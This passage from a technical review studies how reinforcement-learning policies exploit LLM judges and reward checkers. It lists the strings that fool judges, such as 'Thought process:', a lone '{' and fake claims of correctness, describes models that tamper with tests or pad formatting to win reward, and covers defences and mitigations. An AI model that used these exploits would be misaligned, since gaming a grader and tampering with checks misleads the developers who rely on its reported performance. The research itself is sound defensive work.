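The votes could not have helped much in either case, because the judge would tend to make the same mistake in every sample. The experiment changed the prompt and added the votes at the same time, so it can't show what each contributed.

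Zhou's judge had no answer key, so it helped to solve the problem first and use that solution instead. A judge that already has the key gains little from solving the problem itself, and may end up comparing its own solution with the key.

False acceptances also varied unevenly with the judge's size. Among Qwen2.5 models, they were rare at 0.5 billion parameters, common at 1.5 to 3 billion, less common at 7 to 14 billion and common again at 32 to 72 billion. The smallest model had few false acceptances because it was almost useless as a judge, with an agreement with human markers of only 0.10. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models fail because they are the most inclined to solve the problem themselves, but do not establish the mechanism.

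One recommendation is to withhold the question from the judge when it marks maths answers. Without the question, though, the judge may not be able to tell that 0.5π and 90° are the same answer. Outside maths, the judge often can't mark an answer at all without knowing the question.

### Training a judge to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues then tried to fix the judge. They started from an existing set of 160,000 training examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. A typical first sentence states only that solving the problem means finding the sets A and B.

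They added these 20,000 truncated responses to the 160,000 original examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. Other researchers had already fine-tuned the same model on the original examples alone, so comparing the two results can separate the effect of the truncated responses from that of the original examples.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
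| Fine-tuned on 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned with 20,000 truncated responses added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. This is a little surprising, because their verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run. Its verdicts on real attempts were evidently good enough to train on. The truncated responses removed most of the remaining errors.

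The training data contained none of the ten test strings, and its only examples of empty responses were complete sentences. The repaired judge still rejected punctuation and blank spaces, so it had learned more than a list of phrases. Its agreement with human markers was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the truncated responses, so it was not simply rejecting more of everything.

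However, the near-zero rates come from ten strings that contain no answer, so they don't show how often the judge would accept a full page of working that ends in the wrong number, or a response that asserts its own correctness. Zhao and colleagues leave for later work the phrases that models write near the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result. They also don't report training a model against the repaired judge. The judge's highest remaining rate was 2.9%, for a colon on NaturalReasoning, so a policy that answered with a colon often enough would still earn some reward.

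New strings are also easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones close in meaning to the strings they already had. One of the matches, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems. They report this test only for GPT-4o, though the new strings would have been a harder test of the repaired judges than the original ten.

Fine-tuning protected this judge but weakened the one that Huang and colleagues trained. One difference is that their judge wrote out its reasoning, while the repaired judge, like xVerify, gives only a verdict. Giving only a verdict isn't enough to protect a judge, because Zhao and colleagues also asked the general-purpose models for a plain yes or no, and Qwen2.5-72B and the Llama models still accepted most of the strings. The judges with the best record gave only a verdict and were also trained on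 many labelled examples. None of these experiments varied the two separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Changing how the policy learns

The other option is to keep a flawed judge and make it harder for the policy to learn to exploit its flaws. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge. The judge was given the problem, the true answer, and the policy's answer and reasoning. It scored correctness from 1 to 5, and the policy earned extra reward for following a set format.

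The policy soon learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, the markers that format web pages. The judge's scores climbed while accuracy on the test questions peaked early and then fell. As in the earlier experiments, the judge rewarded formatting even though it had the correct answer.

The usual defence is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the policy's reward as its output drifts away from that of the original model. It limits hacking, but it also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalised steepness. In simplified form, their training maximises

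J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's parameters and J(φ) is the average reward. The gradient ∇J(φ) describes how sharply that reward changes when the parameters change slightly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The idea is that a hack often sits on a narrow peak of reward. One arrangement of brackets may earn full marks while a slightly different one earns nothing. A correct solution, by contrast, stays correct under small changes of wording. Penalising steep gradients therefore pushes the policy towards broad, flat regions of high reward. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. It uses the same responses both times, which keeps the extra computation small.

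The next table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test questions. The rule-based rewards come from a program that checks the answer.

| Reward in training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rules, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rules, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

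Without a gradient penalty, training on the judge's reward left the larger policy almost unable to solve the problems. Adding the penalty prevented this and raised accuracy well above the starting point. The penalty only partly made up for the poor judge, since both policies still did better with rule-based rewards. Those rewards work well on GSM8K because its answers are whole numbers.

The gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is less certain than its advantage over no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these maths experiments, and they report trying a higher learning rate for the gradient penalty but not for the KL penalty. The results for the larger policy also come from single runs, while those for the smaller one are averages of three runs.

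A better judge also helped. The smaller policy did about as well with the gradient penalty and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes.

The mathematical argument for the method assumes that outputs vary continuously, which text doesn't, so the support for the method comes from the experiments. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could encourage hacking if a judge rewards a broad, flat region of wrong answers, though they did not see this happen with brackets and tags. The tidy but wrong solutions that Zhou's reference-free judges accepted may be closer to such a region, since many variations on them also passed.

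## Which of a judge's flaws a policy finds in training

A judge may accept a bracket, a stock opening phrase and a bare claim of correctness, but a policy that learns to fool it usually ends up using only one or two of these. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first, using only measurements made before training. All their judges compare an answer with a reference, so the experiment tests which flaws a policy can still exploit when the judge has a reference answer.

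### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues call their main predictor *exposure*: how often the policy writes a flawed pattern, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If a pattern makes up a share p of the starting policy's responses, and each training step uses 256 responses, then

exposure = 256 × p × FPR,

where FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect per step at the start of training.

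In one run, the starting policy sometimes wrote "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." and gave no answer. It did this in 2.13% of its responses, or about 5.5 of the 256 in each step, and the judge accepted the sentence on 61% of problems. The exposure was therefore 3.3 (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61). The policy also sometimes claimed that its answer could be proven from unnamed theorems. The judge accepted this claim on 90% of problems, but it made up only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was 1.4 (256 × 0.0059 × 0.90).

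A developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about the theorems. The policy exploited the advanced algorithms, starting at step 60.

In the main experiment, the policy never exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92 rewards per step. The advanced algorithms were above that level and the theorems were below it. The level would probably be lower in a longer run, because rarer patterns would have time to earn enough rewards. The patterns that policies exploited had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before their use rose sharply, and a pattern that earns 1.92 rewards per step earns 576 in 300 steps.

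### Seven judges and fourteen empty answers

Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns include random characters, fake system notices and "C'est correct". A response counts as one of them only if it has no boxed final answer and no real working.

They first submitted one string for each pattern to seven judges on 471 maths problems. The table shows six of the judges and their accuracy on 1,000 ordinary responses from the policy, half of which were correct.

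| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Empty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | "Thought process:" 86%, "{" 69% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | none above 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | "{" 63%, "Thought process:" 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7% | unnamed theorems 90%, advanced algorithms 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | "Thought process:" 37%, "{" 13% |
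| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not measured | "{" 85%, "Thought process:" 3% |

The seventh judge, General-Verifier, was 98.8% accurate on ordinary responses. Accuracy on such responses is almost useless for predicting whether a judge has these flaws. Qwen2.5-7B and xVerify are equally good at grading real attempts, but one accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer on most problems and the other almost never does.

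The judges saw only the policy's last boxed answer, or the end of the response if it had no box, so tidy but faulty working, which fooled Zhou's reference-free judges, had little chance to influence them. The judges compared the final number with the reference and usually noticed when it was wrong. The responses that could still exploit them were mostly ones with no answer.

### Varying one rate at a time

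The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes any of the 14 strings, so Lyu and colleagues taught it to. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

The experiment used three starting policies, and each pattern had a low dose in one, a medium dose in another and a high dose in the third. A judge's false positive rates are the same for all three policies, but the frequency of each pattern changes. If a different pattern comes to dominate when training begins from a different policy, the judge's flaws can't explain the change.

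There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- 9 runs tested the other three judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used a policy fine-tuned without any of the strings.

The problems had whole-number answers, so a rule-based program could be the held-out check. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

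### The first flaw the policy exploits

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs, and it was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest frequency.

The judge's overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen to produce a more accurate judge, R1-Distill-Verifier. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one.

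The 12 runs began from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies, each seeded with two patterns. They chose pairs in which the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded their predictions before training. Each row of the table covers two runs.

| Judge | Written more often | Accepted more often | Exploited first |
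|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | advanced algorithms (exposure 3.3–3.4) | unnamed theorems (0.9–1.4) | advanced algorithms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (4.3–4.6) | "Thought process:" (1.2–1.5) | "{" |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | fake system notice (1.4–1.6) | unnamed theorems (3.2–3.7) | unnamed theorems |

Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs. This is close to what the arithmetic of GRPO implies, since the pattern with the highest exposure collects rewards fastest at the start. Developers can measure exposure with relatively few samples. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses per policy and set of problems, about 5% of what one training run uses.

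A serious flaw in a judge can have little effect if the policy never triggers it during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that they had altered to accept any response containing the word "python". One small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned to write imitation code with invented results. It ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with a sound checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model that Lyu and colleagues used, never wrote "python" during training and learned arithmetic about as well as with a sound checker.

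### Why hard problems are more dangerous

Suppose that the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a GRPO group. The average reward is q, so an accepted response, with a reward of 1, is 1 − q above average. The standard deviation of eight such marks is √(8q(1 − q)/7), where the 8/7 is the usual correction for a small sample. Dividing the first by the second gives the advantage of an accepted response:

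(1 − q) ÷ √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

A rejected response, with a reward of 0, is q below average, so its advantage is −√(7q/(8(1 − q))).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. The next table uses a typical value for each. Its last row averages the two advantages for a flaw that the judge accepts half the time.

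| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses accepted (q) | 20% | 65% |
| Advantage if accepted | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| Advantage if rejected | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Average for a flaw accepted half the time | 0.70 | −0.29 |

Training reinforces responses that exploit a judge's flaw only if the judge accepts them more often than it accepts the policy's average response. On hard problems, training therefore reinforces responses that exploit this flaw, but on easy ones it suppresses them, because the judge accepts ordinary responses more often than these.

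Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The original policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. Patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not spread on easy problems. The judges were no stricter on those problems, as they accepted 14.7% of the empty answers in both sets. However, the two sets drew on different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

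The same reasoning may explain another result from Egashira and colleagues. When their checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it. The checker always accepted correct answers, so once a model could solve most of the problems, solving them earned more reward than using "python".

This is awkward for developers, because an answer key is also most useful on hard problems. Leaving the hard problems until later may not help. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes. When the easy problems came first, hacking took over earlier than under many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with hacks.

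Deng and colleagues also found that hacking sometimes took longer to dominate a policy that initially hacked more often. This is consistent with the results on exposure, which rank the flaws within a single run. Predicting when hacking will start under different training settings takes more information, such as how many responses the policy writes per problem. Hacking started earlier when the policy wrote more, probably because it was then more likely to find a rare hack.

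### How another flaw can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy later exploited another pattern as well. In all six, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

Suppose that "{", which Qwen2.5-7B accepts on 69% of problems, now fills almost every group. The average reward is then about 0.69, so another "{" gains nothing on average. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts on 86% of problems, still earns more than the average and so becomes more common. In both runs with this pair, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300, even though its initial exposure was below 1.92.

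A pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over only if the policy still produces it. In one of the runs with the advanced algorithms, the claim about unnamed theorems had disappeared from the policy's responses, and the advanced algorithms remained dominant. The judge's false positive rates are therefore a better guide to the later stages of a run than to its start, provided the policy hasn't dropped the pattern with the higher rate.

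### What seeding and small models leave open

Lyu and colleagues ran the three unseeded controls against Qwen2.5-Math, the most vulnerable judge, and saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The original policy wrote one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be under 0.03, about 70 times too low.

Across the main runs, exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. This relationship can't reliably be extended to the unseeded policy. It would put the start of exploitation at around step 10,000, which is far outside the range of the data, and the policy would have changed a great deal by then. The experiment shows how training selects among flaws that a policy's outputs already trigger fairly often, but not how such outputs become common.

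A policy can also learn to exploit a flaw from training data written by other models. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve number puzzles by editing a short program. It sometimes tampered with the test instead, and about 1.2% of the solutions that passed were cheats. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on these solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning, during which their cheating peaked at 80–90% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning but hardly cheated. Lyu and colleagues seeded a larger share of examples, 3–3.8% in the two-pattern runs and about a quarter in the main runs.

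Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without the fine-tuning learned to cheat anyway. One of them, with 3 billion parameters, changed the puzzle's target number, while a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters disabled the test. The fine-tuning may therefore also influence which flaw a policy finds.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unseeded policy that exploited a much stronger judge. Qwen3-4B was learning to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, the policy's scores rose sharply as it began to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections called "Key context". By the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of its answers to questions of the kind it was trained on, though only 16.0% contained the correct answer. When Su had GPT-4o add such formatting to other models'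 answers without changing the content, the scores of those answers rose by 7 to 13 points.

This was one run out of 16, but it shows two limits of the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. They stopped at step 300, before this policy had started to hack. Also, none of their 14 patterns contains an answer, whereas a neatly formatted response may well be correct. Exposure doesn't account for whether a pattern tends to appear in correct solutions, which Egashira and colleagues found to matter. When they rewarded rare phrases that tended to appear in correct solutions, the phrases spread along with those solutions. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong solutions died out, even though the checker rewarded them too.

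It is uncertain how far the results hold for large models. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and got the same kinds of failure, so the failures are not limited to small models. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 46 studies that trained a policy, found that the policies rarely exceeded that size and that 44 of the studies used a Qwen model.

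A more capable policy may also find flaws that nobody has listed, and an audit of known strings would miss them. Even known flaws are hard to measure when the policy rarely exploits them. To estimate how often a 20-billion-parameter model would exploit faulty programming tests, the research group EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit. Early in training, the estimates were hundreds to 100,000 times too low. Most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, and this method rarely samples such reasoning.

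The threshold of 1.92 responses, or 0.75% of the 256 in a step, shouldn't be carried over to larger runs either. Two rewarded responses among 10,000 would influence the average update much less, and Lyu and colleagues did not vary the number.

### Patching one flaw at a time

A developer who notices that a policy has started to answer with "{" can add a rule that rejects that answer. Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of such a rule by repeating four of their runs with one pattern blocked.

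In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because that had been a different one. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Against R1-Distill-Verifier, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure.

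With Qwen2.5-Math as the judge, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the policy exploited the advanced algorithms, which ranked third. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems and the policy's ordinary responses on 26%, so the notice offered little advantage. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that subtracts the average acceptance rate from the pattern's own. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it gives low scores to flaws on easy problems.

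When one flaw is removed, the policy therefore tends to exploit another, usually the one with the next-highest exposure. Developers should patch the flaw with the highest exposure first and continue until no remaining flaw is common enough for the policy to learn to exploit it.

Broader repairs have lasted longer. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to overwhelm the judge by filling its actions with increasingly complex code. The developers added a general check on style and saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments. Su replaced a long marking prompt with a five-line one that tells the judge to check only whether two answers mean the same, and has not seen the problem again in many later runs. In both cases, nobody measured how often a policy would come across the remaining flaws, so they may just have been too rare to turn up in those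 runs.

Retraining the judge can lower many false positive rates at once. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. This cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time, but these affect training only if the policy writes them.

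Developers can also make a policy less likely to find a judge's flaws by changing the policy's training data. Khalifa and colleagues kept every o4-mini solution that passed the test, so cheats got into the fine-tuning data. Checking the solutions against the original puzzle would have removed them. Changing the order of the training problems can also delay hacking. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of how hacking spreads and used it to choose four new orders. In real training runs with these orders, hacking became dominant 97% later on average than with four standard orders, with no loss of accuracy before that point.

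## Reference answers for open-ended writing tasks

Two good replies to the question "What should I look for when buying a car?" may have almost no sentences in common. One might begin with the service history and the other with fuel costs. A judge can therefore only use a reference answer as an example of a good reply and compare the policy's response with it. It can't mark the response wrong just for differing from the reference, as it could with an arithmetic problem.

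*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such examples make judges more accurate and whether training on those judges' choices produces a better policy.

### Telling the judge how to use an example

Shi and colleagues had judges read an instruction and two responses and choose the better response. They wrote two prompts that add a reference answer. With *RefEval*, the judge has to choose the response that follows the instruction better. It must also check facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference a good reply, compare how closely each response comes to it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. With *RefMatch*, the judge only has to pick the response closer to the reference in meaning and style.

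They tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one:

- LLMBar-Natural: 100 pairs with a clear difference in quality
- LLMBar-Adversarial: 319 pairs in which the worse response has a superficial appeal, such as better formatting
- MTBench: 200 pairs from conversations with several turns
- InstruSum: 411 pairs of summaries written to specific instructions
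- HREF: 355 pairs from a benchmark that Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HREF*

Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters acted as judges. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the reference answers. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

| Prompt | Reference written by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's prompt | none | 72.3% |
| LLMBar's prompt | the judge itself | 73.3% |
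| LLMBar's prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| HREF's prompt | none | 72.5% |
| HREF's prompt | GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt | none | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Adding a reference helped little on its own. With LLMBar's prompt, replacing the judge's own draft with GPT-4o's better answer added only 0.7 points, so the judges can't have made much use of it. Shi and colleagues blame the older prompts, which list general criteria and supply the reference without explaining how to use it. RefEval uses the same criteria as their reference-free prompt but adds the reference and instructions for using it, so its 5.4-point gain over that prompt is a fair measure of the combined effect of the two additions.

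Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B's fell by almost a point. GPT-4o went from 86.8% to 87.6% when it judged with references it had written itself. We would expect this pattern if references work mainly by supplying knowledge the judge lacks.

Accuracy rose more than average on LLMBar-Adversarial, from 67.8% to 74.9%, so a reference gives some protection against responses that only look good. But the misleading responses in that dataset are fixed, and no policy was searching for more effective ones.

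### Good responses that differ from the reference

RefEval's rule against extra material is meant to discourage padding, but it can also penalise good ideas. If the reference answer to a question about buying a car covers mileage, price and service history, a response that also recommends an independent inspection goes beyond it. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to leave out useful advice that the reference's writer didn't think of.

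The judge prompt in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public-law exams, carries the same risk. The judge has to assess how well an essay agrees with the model solution. The prompt also emphasises legal argument, but it includes no instructions for marking an essay that argues well for a different conclusion.

Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of the HREF pairs they used, partly because preferences on these tasks are more subjective. A single reference answer is also likely to be least suitable for such tasks. Lyu, Wang and colleagues had included both and gave their judges human-written references. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B agreed with human preferences on seven of their 11 types of task.

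| Task | No reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Creative and other free writing | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Summaries | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact-checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

The two largest gains came on tasks where the supplied text or figures determine the answer. But how open a task is doesn't explain all the results, since free writing gained and fact-checking lost. Each task type had only about 160 pairs on average, so a three-point change could be chance. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people slightly more often on open questions when they had the reference.

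A judge given several references should accept more varied responses than a judge given one. Shi and colleagues had judges compare each pair of responses once per reference, then took the majority vote. Five references from different models gave an accuracy of 82.3%, against 81.4% for the best single reference. Putting three references into one prompt worked less well than using one. On four of the datasets, the two prompts that did this scored 76.2% and 74.8%, against 78.2% for RefEval with a single reference.

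### Training on the judge's choices

For the training experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate these references. Each policy wrote five responses to every instruction. The same model, acting as judge, compared all ten pairs, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the best response to the worst.

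The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another model compares the policy's responses with GPT-4's. In the last row, ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data, replaces the judge.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
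| Imitation, then judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then judge with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval improved on the reference-free judge by 5.6 and 4.9 points for Llama, and by 4.9 and 2.3 points for Qwen, though the 2.3-point gain is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement over the starting models came from imitating the references and from judging without them. Still, a model that judged its own responses with references did about as well as a specially trained reward model, without needing preference labels.

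The benefit was clearest on coding and mathematics, and smaller for Qwen on creative tasks. So part of the gain comes from questions with right or wrong answers, and Arena-Hard has many of these. When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, RefEval's advantage was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because these results differ so widely.

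This is also a limited case of information asymmetry. The policy couldn't see the references while writing its responses, but it had just been trained to reproduce them.

The experiment put little optimization pressure on the judge. The policy wrote all 300,000 responses before DPO training began, so it couldn't learn what the judge rewarded and write more of it. In long online training a policy can do this at every step, and Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy exploited a judge that had the true answer. A few rounds of DPO can also be enough. Zhou's policy fooled a reference-free judge after two rounds, although Zhou had deliberately weakened the policy.

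There was also no held-out human evaluation. GPT-4 Turbo scored AlpacaEval and GPT-4o scored Arena-Hard. Lyu, Wang and colleagues found that all four of their model judges strongly preferred model-written responses to human-written ones in direct comparisons, so a policy that has learned to write like DeepSeek-V3 may win partly because of its style.

### References in online training

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) used references in online training to teach a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories. A judge scored each story on qualities such as pacing and character. The researchers added a published human story to each GRPO group of five stories by the policy, rather than showing the judge a reference. They calculated the human story's advantage with the usual GRPO formula, but used the average and standard deviation of only the policy's five rewards. They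 then multiplied this advantage by a weight that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the policy's stories come to score higher on average than the human story, the human story's advantage turns negative and training pushes the policy away from it. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) also adds the reference to the group, but includes it in the average so that trivial responses fall below the average.

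The policy exploited the scoring even with human stories as references. Shorter stories earned inflated scores because they had fewer sentences to criticise, and models trained towards the positive criteria wrote overwrought prose. Rajendhran and colleagues corrected for length and penalised overwrought language. In a blinded comparison, human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original's.

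Another option is to remove the judge from the training loop. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extract keywords from each reference and write short programs to check length and formatting. For each key point, the content reward is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the response and the reference, divided by the length of the longer of the two keyword lists. Repeating a keyword lengthens the response's list, so it doesn't raise the reward. With three references, the reward for each key point comes from its best match.

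Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 examples raised its average over five benchmarks from 41.0 to 46.4, compared with 44.5 for a trained reward model and 44.0 for DPO. Matching keywords also allows more variation in wording than matching exact text. In the same experiments with the base model, the keyword method reached 39.8, compared with 31.6 for rewarding overlapping runs of words (BLEU). But keywords can't establish whether a sentence is true, because a response that says a full service history is unimportant contains the same keywords as one that says it is essential.

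### When the judge disagrees with the reference

All these methods assume that the reference is good. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do when the reference contradicts their own knowledge. They used factual questions with short answers because these make it easier to tell whether a judge has followed the reference.

For each question, they kept the original reference and made a false one. In a *random swap*, the false reference was an answer of the same type from another question, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer. For each reference, they then wrote a sentence that agreed with it, and they had 13 judges mark both sentences against each reference. A judge was right if it accepted the sentence that matched the reference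 it was given and rejected the other.

With the original references, the judges in the table below were at least 91% accurate on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy fell with the false references. The last two columns are for random swaps.

| Judge | Fall, random swap | Fall, plausible swap | Matching answers rejected | Contradicting answers accepted |
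|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 24 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30 | 3 | 42% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24 | 5 | 25% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 4 | 46% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 13 | 73% | 8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 29 | 6 | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 1% | 7% |

GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of the answers that matched a random reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it rejected 86%. The plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes in real answer keys, and they did much less damage.

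Lee and colleagues conclude that a larger model is no safer, and the results for the three Qwen-2.5 judges support this. But the two judges in the table that reason at length before answering were far more faithful to the reference. Prompting an ordinary model to reason didn't have the same effect. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's drop on plausible swaps from 13 points to 8, but increased the drop on random swaps from 37 to 40 and the drop on SciQ from 49 to 66. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the 37-point drop on random swaps to 23.

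Another of their tests suggests that the judges' own beliefs are the cause. Accuracy hardly fell when the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. Judges also followed false references more often on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is probably weaker.

### When overruling the reference is right

A judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy fails the test, but it also prevents a false statement from earning reward. Real references do contain mistakes. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge of early literacy, found that some of its lists of expected answers lacked valid synonyms, so a judge that followed them strictly would have rejected correct answers.

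A reference is most useful when the judge's own answer would be wrong. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models could correctly grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, because the reference corrected them. A judge that trusts its own knowledge over the reference loses this benefit.

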